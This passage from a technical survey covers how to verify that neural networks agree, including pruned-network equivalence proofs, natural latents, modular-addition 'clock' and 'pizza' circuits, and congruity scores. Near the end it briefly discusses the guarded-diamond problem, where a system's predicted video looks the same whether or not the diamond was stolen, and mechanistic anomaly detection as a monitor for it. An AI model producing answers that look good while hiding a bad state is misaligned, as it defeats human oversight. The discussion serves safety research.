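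Teuber and colleagues turned this idea into a third kind of equivalence. Networks often use the softmax function to convert their scores into probabilities. Given a threshold δ of at least one half, f₂ must have the same top label as f₁ on every input in the region where f₁ gives its top label a probability of at least δ. On all other inputs, f₂ may give any label.

If the top label has a probability of at least δ, its score must exceed every other score by at least

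$$\ln\frac{\delta}{1-\delta}$$

For δ = 0.9, the lead is at least ln 9, or about 2.20. If we can prove that no score differs by more than 1.09 between the networks, the lead can shrink by at most 2.18, so the second network must keep the same top label.

Ordinary Top-1 equivalence gives the verifier no such margin. Where f₁ has two nearly equal scores, even a tiny difference between the networks' outputs could change the top label. Tracking differences therefore didn't help Teuber and colleagues prove Top-1 equivalence. On one set of digit networks, VeryDiff found 1,401 proofs with difference tracking and 1,433 without it, because the extra calculation took time.

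The confidence condition also makes it possible to prove a guarantee for a large region, where full Top-1 equivalence usually fails because pruning almost always changes some labels near the boundary between classes. However, a very high confidence threshold may exclude nearly all of the region. The guarantee also relies on the confidence of f₁, which Teuber and colleagues treat as trustworthy because engineers have already checked that network.

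### Network sizes and running times

The table gives results from three of the tests. VeryDiff ran on a single processor thread, with a limit of two minutes per case for the digit networks and ten minutes for the particle networks. The particle networks classify measurements from the Large Hadron Collider, where the software has to be small and fast.

| Networks | Property | Cases | Proved | Refuted |
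|---|---|---|---|---|
| digits, two layers of 100 neurons | every output within 1.0 | 701 | 352 | 62 |
| digits, up to three layers of 1,024 | one output within 1.0 | 1,089 | 457 | 242 |
| particles, 40 to 160 neurons before pruning | same label where f₁ is confident | 1,600 | 77 | 1,427 |

The digit proofs covered only small regions around 100 reference images. In some regions, every pixel could change slightly, while in others, 15 to 24 chosen pixels could take any value and the rest stayed fixed. For the first row of the table, VeryDiff found 352 proofs when it tracked the difference directly and 23 when it didn't.

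The particle networks had only 16 inputs, so Teuber and colleagues could test much larger regions, up to three standard deviations from the average in every feature. They pruned and retrained four networks in ten ways each, and tested each of the 40 resulting networks with five region sizes and eight confidence thresholds. In 17 of the 40, accuracy had fallen from about 75% to below 57%, so it isn't surprising if those failed.

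The other 23 networks stayed within about one percentage point of the original accuracy. Even if all 680 cases for the damaged networks failed, at least 747 of the 920 cases for these 23 must have failed. So in most of these cases, a network with almost the same accuracy as the original still gave a different label somewhere in the region, on an input where the original was confident.

Proving agreement can take minutes even for a small network. Teuber and colleagues took a network with two layers of 20 neurons, pruned 10% of the neurons and briefly retrained it. VeryDiff needed 300 seconds to prove that the pruned network agreed with the original wherever the original was at least 90% confident. Without tracking the difference between the two networks, it had covered only 19% of the region when it reached the ten-minute limit.

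*SimCert* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) handles larger networks by allowing exceptions. It certifies that two networks' outputs stay within ε of each other on at least a given share of the region, such as 99.99%. Its largest network has five layers of 2,048 neurons, but only 30 randomly chosen pixels can change, and the certificate covers only a limited range around a reference image. After 1% pruning, that range was about 9% wider than for a proof with no exceptions.

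The method can be very conservative. In the paper's small example, it raises the share that can be certified from 13.9% to 23.6%, but a direct calculation from the same bounds gives 77.8%. Random sampling is also a strong alternative. If about 92,000 inputs sampled uniformly from the region all stay within ε, we can be 99.99% confident that at least 99.99% of the region does too. The certificate removes the remaining statistical doubt, but it still doesn't identify the exceptions.

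The newest work by Athavale and colleagues, from June 2026, compares one network's outputs on two similar inputs instead of two networks' outputs on the same input. It handles layers of 500 neurons, networks with six layers of 50, and up to 561 inputs, whereas earlier methods for this problem reached 15 neurons. Those sizes don't carry over directly to comparisons of two networks, because in this work both inputs go through the same weights.

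Another use is to check explanations of how a network works. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) pairs a network with a "circuit", a part of it that is supposed to reproduce its behaviour on some task. A verifier then tries to prove that, for every input near a given one, the two scores for the correct label differ by no more than a set tolerance. A proof could show that the explanation holds for untested inputs, but only near the given one.

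### Regions and concepts that nobody can write down

A verifier needs an exact description of the region. A limit on how much each pixel may change is easy to write as a set of inequalities, but nobody knows how to write down the set of all tissue images that a new hospital might produce. A box large enough to contain all those images would also contain vast amounts of noise, so two networks could agree on every real image in it and still fail the test because they label some of the noise differently.

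Large regions also take a lot of computation to check. When the bounds are too loose, verifiers split the region and compute new bounds for each part. Halving the range of every pixel in a 784-pixel digit image would give 2⁷⁸⁴ parts. Verifiers choose splits to avoid this, but no known method keeps the number of parts manageable in every case.

The methods also work best when one network is an edited copy of the other. If we copy f₁ and swap its two neurons, the copy computes exactly the same function. But a verifier that compares the neurons in order would match x₁ + x₂ with x₁ − x₂, so the difference is 2x₂ for the first pair and −2x₂ for the second. Simple bounds then allow the outputs to differ by up to 2, even though they are identical.

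Swapping the neurons back would solve the problem in this case. But two networks trained from different random seeds usually have no such exact match between their neurons, so tracking differences is unlikely to help much with the pairs that most need comparing. Teuber and colleagues found that the advantage of tracking differences shrank as the two networks' weights moved further apart, and when the networks had four hidden layers instead of two.

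A proof may also not apply exactly to the program in use. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) defines the verification problem for a theoretical network that calculates with real numbers, whereas a computer rounds them. Teuber and colleagues acknowledge that the available equivalence verifiers don't fully account for rounding errors. These errors matter most when two scores are almost equal.

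A verifier can't compare a network with a person's concept, because the concept has no weights to examine. It can prove that a compressed network matches the original, but that makes the compressed network only as trustworthy as the original. If a network for diagnosing skin lesions relies on surgical ink, a proof that its pruned copy is equivalent would show that the copy makes the same mistake.

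We could train a second network to imitate a person's judgments and verify the original network against it, but we would then need to know whether the imitation matches the person on unfamiliar images. The search that Golan and colleagues developed can help by finding images on which the two networks disagree, so that the person can judge those first. It can't find images that both networks mislabel in the same way.

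## Two world models that make the same predictions

The methods so far compare labels, but many systems predict what they will observe next, such as a word, a video frame or a measurement. To do this, they often use latent variables, which are quantities they never observe directly. A model that predicts rainfall in two neighbouring towns might have a latent variable for whether a storm is passing over. Two models can make the same predictions with different latent variables, a problem that the philosopher W. V. O. Quine made famous. If a model has nothing that corresponds to "storm", we may not be able to use it to find out whether a storm is passing over, even if it predicts rainfall well.

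Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, work out when one model's latent must be recoverable from another's. Their two modellers, Alice and Bob, give the same probabilities to a pair of observations, X₁ and X₂, but Alice explains them with a latent A and Bob with a latent B. Alice wants a guarantee that A is a function of B, so that knowing B is enough to work out A. She doesn't know which latent Bob uses, so the guarantee has to cover every latent that fully explains how the observations are related.

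### Mediation and redundancy

Suppose two photographs show the same animal, which is either a dog or a cat. The photographer picks the background for each separately, and either photograph alone is enough to tell the species.

A latent Λ mediates between the observations if they are independent once we know its value:

$$P(X_1,X_2\mid\Lambda)=P(X_1\mid\Lambda)\,P(X_2\mid\Lambda)$$

The species mediates between the photographs, meaning that once we know the species, we can't learn anything more about the second photograph from the first. If we didn't know the species, seeing a dog in the first photograph would lead us to expect a dog in the second.

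A latent is redundant if each observation alone determines it:

$$\Lambda=f_1(X_1)=f_2(X_2)\quad\text{with probability 1}$$

Here f₁ and f₂ are classifiers in the sense of the earlier sections, except that they may have more than two labels.

| Latent | Mediates | Redundant |
|---|---|---|
| species | yes | yes |
| species and both backgrounds | yes | no |
| the whole first photograph | yes | no |
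| a constant | no | yes |

Wentworth and Lorell call a latent with both properties a natural latent. One of their examples is the temperature of a gas in equilibrium. We can estimate it precisely from any reasonably large chunk of the gas, and once we know it, the detailed states of two well-separated chunks are almost independent.

### Why a mediator determines a redundant latent

Their central theorem is that any latent M that mediates between the observations determines any redundant latent R. Intuitively, M must contain all the information the observations share, which includes R.

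A short calculation proves the exact version when R has a finite number of values. Fix a value of M, and let p be the probability, given that value, that R equals r. Since R equals both f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂), the probability that both functions output r is also p. But X₁ and X₂ are independent given M, so this probability is also p × p. Then p = p², so p is either 0 or 1. Once we know M, each value of R is either impossible or certain, so M determines R.

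If Alice's latent is natural, this gives her the guarantee. Her latent is redundant and Bob's is a mediator, so Bob's latent determines hers. If Bob's latent is also natural, each determines the other, so the two contain the same information even if they represent it differently.

Alice gets the guarantee only if her latent satisfies redundancy, meaning that it is a function of each photograph alone. The whole first photograph, X₁, is always a mediator, because once we know it, we can't learn anything more about the second, X₂, from it. Bob could therefore use X₁ as his latent, and Alice's latent would then have to be a function of X₁. He could also use X₂, so her latent must be a function of X₂ too. For example, if Alice used the species and both backgrounds, Bob could use the species alone, and nobody could recover the backgrounds from that.

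The theorem proves that a translation exists, but the translation may be hard to find or compute. If Bob's latent is the whole first photograph, for example, the species is a function of it, but computing that function means recognizing a dog in a photograph. A reviewer of *Natural Latents: The Math*, an earlier post on the theory, raises a similar problem for interpreting models. A model with plenty of computing power might replace the concept "tree" with a complete list of types of tree, which contains the same information in a less accessible form.

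### Two batches of 1,000 coin flips

Exact natural latents are rare, so Wentworth and Lorell also prove an approximate version. They measure error with the conditional entropy H(R | X), which is the average number of bits we still need to specify R once we know X. A fair coin flip that we know nothing about has an entropy of one bit. The theorem becomes

$$H(R\mid M)\;\le\;\varepsilon_{\text{med}}+\varepsilon_1+\varepsilon_2$$

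where ε₁ and ε₂ are the entropies of R given X₁ and given X₂. The mediation error ε_med is the mutual information that remains between the observations once we know M.

In their example, Carol has a coin of unknown bias and considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times and notes the median, which is heads if more than half the flips are heads and tails if fewer are, with a fixed rule for ties. Then she does the same with another 1,000 flips. The bias is an exact mediator, since the flips are independent once we know it. The median is almost redundant, because the two batches nearly always have the same median. By my calculation, their medians differ about 1.8% of the time, mostly when the coin is close to fair.

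Given the second batch, the median of the first has an entropy of 0.058 bits. Wentworth and Lorell count this error twice and conclude that the bias determines the median to within about 0.12 bits. They leave halving this bound as an exercise. The formula above halves it because the first batch determines its own median exactly, so ε₁ = 0 and the bound is 0 + 0 + 0.058 bits. The true entropy of the median given the bias is about 0.041 bits, so both bounds hold and the smaller one is fairly tight.

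The bias is harder to share than the median. *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* (2026) measures how much more Carol would learn about a latent from the second batch after seeing the first. For the bias, a second batch doubles her data, which halves the variance of her estimate and gives her half a bit of information, however large the batches are. She could round the bias to one decimal place, and both batches would usually give the same rounded figure, but that figure would no longer explain all of the similarity between the batches.

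### Inputs to which the shared model gives no probability

The guarantee assumes that Alice and Bob make the same predictions, and it holds with probability 1 under those predictions. If the animals later appear in different proportions, the exact guarantee still holds, for the same reason that a disagreement rate of zero stays at zero when the distribution shifts within its original support.

The theorem implies nothing about inputs that have zero probability under the shared distribution. Suppose Alice and Bob both use the species as their latent, and both assign zero probability to seeing a wolf. Bob's rule for reading the species from a photograph could label a wolf "dog" or "cat". Changing this label doesn't affect his predictions, mediation or redundancy, which depend only on probabilities under the shared distribution. The theorem's assumptions hold either way, so it can't rule out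 that Alice's rule labels the wolf "dog" while Bob's labels it "cat".

The approximate guarantee can also fail inside the support, because entropy is an average. If Carol's next coins are all perfectly fair, the medians of her two batches will agree only about half the time. Nearly fair coins were possible under her original assumptions, but too rare to raise the average error much.

Exact natural latents also depend on some combinations being impossible. *Natural Latents: The Math* calls these probabilities of zero "extremely load-bearing". In the photograph example, a photograph of a dog is never paired with one of a cat. If every first photograph could appear with every second one, f₁(x₁) would have to equal f₂(x₂) for every possible pair, so both functions would be constant.

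*Two Classical Answers to "What do Two Variables Share?"* (2026) shows how fragile this is. Let X₁ be a fair coin flip and let X₂ be a copy of it, except that with some probability a new flip replaces the copy. The last column of the table shows the error from using X₁ as an approximately natural latent.

| Chance of replacement | Largest exactly redundant latent | Mutual information | Error when X₁ is the latent |
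|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 bit | 1.000 bits | 0 bits |
| 1% | 0 bits | 0.955 bits | 0.045 bits |
| 10% | 0 bits | 0.714 bits | 0.286 bits |

A 1% chance of replacement eliminates the exact latent but only slightly degrades the approximate one. So only the approximate theorem applies to most real observations.

Some of the error is unavoidable. *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* derives a rule that connects the two kinds of error for any latent and any pair of observations:

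$$I(\Lambda;X_2\mid X_1)+I(\Lambda;X_1\mid X_2)=I(\Lambda;X_1,X_2)-I(X_1;X_2)+I(X_1;X_2\mid\Lambda)$$

I stands for mutual information. The left side is the information each observation would add about the latent once we had seen the other. The right side is how much more information the latent carries about the observations than they carry about each other, plus the mediation error. A latent that fully explains two noisy observations usually has to contain more information than they share, and neither observation can supply all of the extra.

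For two almost identical measurements whose joint distribution is Gaussian, no latent can bring all these errors below about 0.21 bits. That error is small if the measurements share ten bits of information, but it is a large part of the concept if they share only half a bit.

### Predictions that are almost equal

Two systems trained on different data will never make exactly the same predictions, so Alice and Bob's equal probabilities are an idealization. In *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024), Wentworth gives a counterexample to a claim he had hoped to prove, that agents with similar predictions have similar natural latents.

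A channel transmits a message of one million random bits. If the channel works, the output equals the input, and if it is broken, the output is unrelated to the input. Alice is almost sure that the channel works and assigns a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰, about one in a quadrillion, to it being broken. Bob is almost sure that it is broken and assigns the same probability to it working.

Alice can use the message as her latent, and Bob can use a constant. Each latent is natural under its owner's predictions to within about a billionth of a bit, but Alice's contains a million bits about the observations and Bob's contains none.

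Wentworth measures the distance between the two models' predictions with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average evidence, in bits, that an observation from one distribution provides against the other. The divergence is only about 50 bits in each direction, while the latents differ by a million bits.

One response is that Alice and Bob's predictions aren't similar in any ordinary sense, since she expects the output to match the input and he expects it not to. *Minimal motivation of natural latents* points out that they could settle such a difference by experiment, and here a single message would be enough. A reader of Wentworth's post also doubted that the result was a problem, because one decisive experiment can reasonably change which concepts scientists use.

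In a variant that is harder to dismiss, Alice is certain that the channel never works, while Bob thinks it works once in every 1,000 messages. Their predictions differ noticeably for only one message in 1,000. Alice can still use a constant as her latent. Bob's latent can be "broken" when the channel fails and the message itself when it works, which is natural to within about 0.011 bits. Bob's latent contains about 1,000 bits on average, and Alice's contains none. The two latents rarely differ, but when they do, Bob has a concept that Alice lacks entirely. They might also need thousands of messages to discover this.

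Wentworth suggests some repairs, including a different measure of distance and a particular way of building the latent. In an update to the post, he proves that latents built this way stay similar when the predictions are similar. He calls the bound mediocre because it gets worse as the number of observed variables grows. Another reader suggests that realistic agents would avoid the problem by keeping "the channel works" and "the channel is broken" as separate hypotheses, each with its own latents.

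### How to divide the observations

The theorem also assumes that Alice and Bob divide their observations into X₁ and X₂ in the same way. Different divisions of the same data can produce different natural latents. Suppose the two photographs now share a background as well as a species, and the photographer chose the background without regard to the species. If we divide the data by photograph, the natural latent is the species and the background together. If we put both animals in X₁ and both backgrounds in X₂, the two parts are independent, so the natural latent is a constant.

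The size of the parts matters too. According to *Natural Latents: The Math*, two single flips of a coin with unknown bias have no good natural latent, because one flip gives too little information about the bias. Two long batches of flips have a much better one. Wentworth and Lorell usually picture the parts as separated in space or time, a reasonable default for physical objects, but they have no general rule for choosing parts. The reviewer of the earlier post called the lack of a rule a limit of the theory, though not an urgent one, and added that Wentworth and Lorell seemed to have had difficulty building useful applications.

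### "Good" and "seems good but is bad"

A reader interested in AI alignment raises another objection. Even if "good" is a natural concept, "seems good but is bad" may be just as natural, so we could find the natural concepts in a machine's model and still not know which one was "good".

Suppose each of two observations reveals whether an action is good and whether it seems good. The natural latent then has four values, one for each combination. There are 2⁴ = 16 ways to assign yes or no to the four values, and each gives a redundant latent, because anything we can compute from a redundant latent is redundant too. "Good", "seems good" and "seems good but is bad" are three of the 16. The theorem guarantees that Bob's latent contains enough information to compute any of them, but Alice can't learn from the theorem which one Bob means by "good".

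Labelled examples can narrow the list of possible meanings. But if every labelled action is as good or bad as it seems, four meanings still fit the labels, as with the smiling faces labelled "HAPPY". Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that people would still have to work out which words refer to which latents.

A more serious problem arises if the observations don't reveal whether the action is really good. In an online discussion of *Natural latents*, a reader suggested using the theorem to learn from a machine's observations without seeing them. If the machine's latent is a mediator and the concept a person cares about is redundant, the machine could gather new observations and the person could work out the concept from its latent. The reader added that people often care about things that ordinary sensors don't determine. For example, the video of the guarded diamond can look the same whether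 or not the diamond is there. "The diamond is safe" is then not redundant across the video frames, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. Someone replied that updates from new observations might also run into the problem of tiny mixtures.

### Condensation

Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation (2025) gives another reason to expect shared concepts. In *Condensation*, Demski (2025) contrasts it with Shannon's information theory, which studies how to encode information when we have to encode all of it. Condensation also considers how well a model organizes information for someone who needs only part of it.

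For the earlier photographs with separate backgrounds, we assume that the species and the two backgrounds each take one bit to record. The table shows how many bits we have to read to reconstruct each photograph alone, or both together, under three ways of storing them.

| How the model stores the data | First photograph | Second photograph | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| the species once, and each background separately | 2 | 2 | 3 |
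| everything in one latent | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| each photograph separately | 2 | 2 | 4 |

Only the model in the first row reaches the minimum in every column. With two observations, a model that reaches every minimum must have a natural shared latent. The latents for the first photograph take exactly as many bits as the photograph itself, so the photograph determines them, including the shared one. The second photograph also determines the shared latent in this way, so the shared latent is redundant. Because the model also reaches the minimum for both photographs together, the separate latents cannot overlap, and the shared latent must account for everything the photographs have in common. Any two models that reach every minimum therefore have equivalent shared latents.

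Real models won't have perfect scores, but Eisenstat's main result, which *Research directions in condensation* calls the objectivity theorem, does not require them. Kirchner (2026) summarizes it in *Elementary condensation* as, roughly, the claim that any two agents who divide up the data well enough will agree on its concepts.

Wentworth and Lorell's guarantee for Alice requires only that Bob's latent be a mediator, even a very wasteful one such as the whole first photograph. Condensation requires both models to be well organized, but it covers larger sets of observations in which some concepts are relevant to only a few of them. A machine trained to predict accurately has no obvious reason to organize its latents this well, unless it has limited memory or must answer many different questions. Condensation also starts from a known probability distribution and a fixed division into observations,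 so it doesn't remove the difficulties with wolves or with dividing up the photographs.

### Identifying latents from the form of the model

Identifiability theorems instead make assumptions about the form of the model, and ask how far the predictions then determine its latents. A simple case applies to many language models. Such a model converts a text x into a list of numbers f(x), its final activations, and has a list of weights g(y) for each possible next token y. The probability of y is proportional to exp(f(x)·g(y)), where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Comparing y with a fixed reference token y₀ gives

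$$\ln\frac{P(y\mid x)}{P(y_0\mid x)}=f(x)\cdot\big(g(y)-g(y_0)\big)$$

If Alice's and Bob's models give the same probabilities, the left side is the same for both. Each token then gives one linear equation connecting Alice's activations with Bob's. If Alice's model has k activations and its token weights vary in k independent directions, these equations determine her activations from his:

$$f_A(x)=M\,f_B(x)$$

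The matrix M is the same for every text. This conclusion is stronger than the one from natural latents, because the translation is linear, we can calculate it, and nobody has to divide up the observations. But the conclusion applies only to the final activations of models with this form, and a person's concepts may not have that form.

A linear translation can also mix concepts. Alice's model might use one activation for "good" and another for "seems good", while Bob's uses their sum and their difference. Matching the individual concepts requires further assumptions, such as assumptions about how they vary independently of each other. As with natural latents, the equations hold only for texts on which the predictions agree. Two models that match on every training text can therefore have unrelated activations on a new kind of text.

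Small differences in the predictions can also cause problems. If Alice's model assigns a token a probability of one in a million and Bob's assigns it one in a billion, the two models have almost the same average predictive accuracy. But their log probabilities for that token differ by ln 1,000, or about 6.9, and the equations for M use log probabilities.

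## Modular addition, where two networks can agree on every input

Modular addition has a finite number of inputs, so we can check whether two networks agree on all of them. If they do, we only have to compare how they reach their answers.

Addition modulo p means adding two whole numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by p. On a 12-hour clock, three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock, so 10 + 3 = 1 modulo 12. Researchers often use a prime such as 59, which gives 59 × 59 = 3,481 pairs of inputs. These pairs are the task's only inputs, so two networks that get every pair right have an agreement rate of 1 under any input distribution.

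### The clock and the pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found that networks with perfect accuracy on this task can use different algorithms. Both algorithms place each number a on a circle at the angle wa, where w is 360° × k/p and the whole number k determines the order of the numbers around the circle.

In the "clock" algorithm, which Nanda and colleagues had already described, the network adds the two angles. In the "pizza" algorithm, it averages the two points to get a point inside the circle, then uses that point's direction. The table shows both methods for 10 + 3 modulo 12, with k = 1.

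| Step | Clock | Pizza |
|---|---|---|
| place the numbers | 300° and 90° | (0.50, −0.87) and (0, 1) |
| combine them | 300° + 90° = 390°, the same as 30° | the average is (0.25, 0.07), in the direction 15° |
| find the answer | 1 is at 30° | twice 15° is 30°, where 1 is |

Adding angles requires multiplication, since cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y. The pizza method needs only averages and absolute values, which ReLU neurons can compute easily. The two algorithms give each possible answer c these scores:

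$$Q_{\text{clock}}=\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big),\qquad Q_{\text{pizza}}=\big|\cos\big(w(a-b)/2\big)\big|\,\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big)$$

The extra factor in the pizza score is the average point's distance from the centre. It multiplies every answer's score equally, so both algorithms choose the same answer unless the factor is zero. For 10 and 3, the factor is 0.26. For 1 and 7, which are opposite each other on the clock face, it is zero, so every answer scores zero and the pizza method can't single out the right one.

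No two numbers are exactly opposite when p is an odd prime, but some are nearly opposite. The networks therefore use several circles with different values of k. One pizza network used k = 3, 17 and 44. For two numbers that differ by 29, the factor is only 0.08 on the circle with k = 3, but it is 0.44 and 0.39 on the other two, so the network can use those to determine the answer.

Zhong and colleagues distinguished the algorithms by looking at more than the final answers:

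| Measurement | Pizza network | Clock network |
|---|---|---|
| similarity between the effects of changing each input's vector | 99.4% | 33.4% |
| spread of the right answer's score among pairs with the same difference, relative to all pairs | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| accuracy when only three circles remain | 91.4% | 100% |

The pizza algorithm starts by averaging the two input vectors, so changing either one has the same effect on the score. The clock algorithm multiplies them, so the effect of changing one depends on the other. When the researchers isolated a single circle in the pizza network, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the network's scores, compared with 75% for the clock formula.

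On that single circle, the pizza network failed on every pair with certain differences, while the clock network's accuracy didn't depend on the difference. Two networks can therefore agree on every input and still disagree after the same edit to both. Anyone planning to compress them would need to know this, but no test on the original table could reveal it.

Which algorithm a network learned depended partly on attention, the mechanism that lets a transformer vary how much each input contributes. Networks with nearly constant attention tended to learn the pizza algorithm, and those with ordinary attention the clock. Some seemed to combine the two. Only 34% of the one-layer networks arranged the numbers in circles, and Zhong and colleagues left most of the other arrangements unexplained.

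### One algorithm or two?

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that the clock and the pizza are two versions of one abstract algorithm. They compare this to a search program that can store its list of places to visit in different ways without changing the search method.

Their algorithm resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. This works because 7 × 13 = 91. A prime such as 59 can't be split into smaller factors, so McCracken and colleagues replace exact remainders with groups of numbers that lie near each other on a circle. Each neuron responds to one such group. Each circle orders the numbers differently, so groups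 from several circles together identify one answer.

They tested this description on networks with one to four layers and found that the number of different circles grew roughly with the logarithm of p, as their theory predicted. In many of the networks, they could replace the neurons with simple wave functions and still get every answer right. This is good evidence that the description captures something the networks share. But the description fits both the clock and the pizza, so it can't be used to tell which of them a network uses.

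A later paper with many of the same authors, *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025), goes further and concludes that the clock does not arise naturally in practice. The researchers examined the first layer of neurons in the clock and pizza networks that Zhong and colleagues had published. In both, the neurons for a given circle arranged the inputs in almost the same flat disc, as the pizza algorithm would, and two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variation. Hundreds of newly trained networks showed similar patterns.

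Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also include networks that keep the two inputs separate, using the four numbers cos wa, sin wa, cos wb and sin wb. The disc uses only two sums, cos wa + cos wb and sin wa + sin wb. They count both as one family because we can calculate the sums from the four numbers. This is a looser standard than requiring equivalent information, since we can't recover the four numbers from the sums, which are the same whichever input comes first.

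Whether the networks are the same depends on the level of description:

| What we compare | Clock and pizza networks |
|---|---|
| answers | identical |
| abstract algorithm | the same, according to McCracken and colleagues |
| arrangement of inputs in the first layer of neurons | nearly the same, according to Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues |
| scores and responses to small changes | different, according to Zhong and colleagues |
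| individual weights | different |

The later papers weaken the case that the two original networks use separate algorithms, although the measured differences between the networks remain.

### From a shared mechanism to unseen inputs

On most tasks we can't check every input, so it would be useful to predict agreement from a shared mechanism. If two networks faithfully implement the same algorithm on all inputs, and the algorithm determines the answer, then they must agree on all inputs. An approximate version also holds. If the first network's output is always within η₁ of the algorithm's and the second's is always within η₂, then

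$$|f_1(x)-f_2(x)|\le |f_1(x)-A(x)|+|A(x)-f_2(x)|\le\eta_1+\eta_2$$

where A(x) is the algorithm's output.

Understanding the mechanism can also reduce the number of checks needed. To show that a clock network adds correctly, we could check the positions of the 59 numbers and then prove that the later layers can add any two angles. That would cover all 3,481 pairs without testing each one.

Researchers usually check faithfulness on a sample of inputs, which can miss exceptions. Suppose someone adds a neuron that changes a clock network's answer only for 17 + 30. A test on 200 random pairs would miss that case about 94% of the time, and the clock description would then appear faithful. We could find the error by checking every pair, but we can't check every input to a language model.

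If 200 random inputs reveal no failures, the algorithm could still fail on up to about 1.5% of that distribution, by the bound from the section on random seeds. We could get the same bound on the networks' disagreement by comparing their answers on 200 random inputs, without studying their mechanisms. A mechanistic explanation improves on that comparison only if we have some reason to trust it beyond the sample.

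Comparing weights is one way to avoid choosing test inputs. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (2026) introduces a measure of how similar two networks' functions are, calculated directly from their weights. It works only for networks with a modified architecture, so it can't yet replace tests on ordinary transformers.

### Interpretive equivalence

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) try to tell whether two networks use the same algorithm without first working out what the algorithm is. They define an interpretation as a high-level description of a network's algorithm, and its implementations as the networks that fit that description. Two interpretations are equivalent if they have the same implementations, and approximately equivalent if every implementation of each is close to some implementation of the other.

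Nobody can list all the implementations, so Sun and Toneva generate a few by altering the networks. Their algorithm, Congruity, works as follows:

1. Find components of each network that don't affect the task, and change or remove some of them to make altered versions.
2. Give one point if the first network's activations are at least as close to those of its own altered version as to the second network's. Do the same for the second network.
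3. Repeat this n times and add up the points to get s.

"Close" means that a linear formula can convert one set of activations into the other with little error. The final score is

$$\text{congruity}=1-\left|\frac{s}{n}-1\right|$$

If the networks share an interpretation, each should have an even chance of being closer to its own altered version, giving an average of one point per round and a congruity of 1. If they don't, each should always be closer to its own altered version, giving two points per round and a congruity of 0. An average of 1.4 points gives a congruity of 0.6. However, congruity is also 1 if the first network always earns its point and the second never does, even though the comparisons are then completely predictable.

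Sun and Toneva first tested the algorithm on networks that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six programs for this, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 networks from each. Networks from the same program had high congruity. Average congruity was 0.43 within the sorting group and 0.01 between the sorting and counting groups.

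They then tested language models on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". Earlier studies had found that GPT-2 models use one mechanism for this and Pythia models use another. Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. This matches the earlier findings, but the scores could partly reflect the training data and many design choices that models in the same family also share.

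These experiments don't test whether high congruity predicts agreement on new kinds of input. The networks in the first experiment were all at least 96% accurate, so two networks with the same interpretation could still disagree on up to 8% of lists. Sun and Toneva's theorems also assume that the two networks' outputs are close on the task, so we can't use them to prove that the outputs will be close elsewhere.

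The altered versions have the same weakness as the test on 200 pairs. If a component matters only on untested inputs, it will seem irrelevant to the task. The algorithm could then remove the extra neuron from the altered clock network and treat the result as another implementation of the same interpretation, even though the two networks give different answers for 17 + 30.

### Similar representations, different predictions

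Congruity compares representations, the activations inside a network. Similar representations don't guarantee similar answers, as image networks show. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich, 2025) compared networks trained to resist small image changes that would otherwise cause mistakes. An earlier study had suggested that such training makes networks highly similar.

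On ImageNet, the more robust networks had more similar representations by four measures, but they agreed less often on the labels of ordinary images. Robust training usually lowers accuracy, which leaves more room for disagreement, but agreement was far below the highest level their accuracies allowed.

Klabunde and colleagues traced the differences to the final layer, which turns the representation into a label. Two networks can represent an animal the same way but place the boundary between "wolf" and "dog" differently. When the researchers retrained the final layers, the networks' predictions became more similar. On three of the four measures, the representations were more similar for images on which the networks disagreed than for those on which they agreed.

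The result also depended on the images. Klabunde and colleagues changed pictures until a network represented them almost like pictures from another class. These altered images contain the features the network relies on. As robustness increased, networks agreed more on the altered images but less on ordinary ones. On two other datasets, greater robustness didn't consistently make the representations of ordinary images more similar.

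### Several explanations for one network

A network can also have more than one mechanistic explanation. Sun and Toneva cite a 2025 result by Méloux and colleagues that one circuit can fit several high-level algorithms and one algorithm can fit several circuits.

For example, suppose a network receives two numbers, a and b, and computes

$$u=\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b),\qquad v=\mathrm{ReLU}(b-a)$$

The network answers "yes" if u or v is above 0.5. During training, the inputs a and b are always 0 or 1. One explanation is that u detects when a is larger than b, and v detects when b is larger than a. Another is that u detects when a is on (above zero) and b is off, and v detects the reverse.

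Both explanations correctly describe both neurons and the final answer on all four training inputs. For the new input a = 2 and b = 1, the first explanation predicts "yes" because a is larger, while the second predicts "no" because both inputs are on. The network outputs "yes". We can tell which explanation is right by reading the formula, but someone who had only recorded activations during training could not. This is the same problem as fitting several classifiers to the same labels, except that here the explanations also fit the activations.

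Restricting how we match an explanation to a network can rule out some alternative explanations. Without restrictions, almost any network can count as implementing almost any algorithm that gives the same outputs, so a shared interpretation implies nothing beyond the agreement we already observed. But if the restrictions are very strict, two networks may count as different because of details that don't affect any answer.

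### Mechanistic anomaly detection

Mechanistic anomaly detection is meant to work without a complete explanation. The Alignment Research Center proposed it in 2022 as an approach to the problem of the guarded diamond and the two reporters. The idea is to start with inputs on which people trust a network's answers and study what happens inside the network when it produces them. A detector then flags any new answer that seems to arise for different reasons.

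In the diamond example, the predicted video would look the same after the theft, but for a different reason. The detector might flag the change in the system's internal calculations, which a person watching the video could not see.

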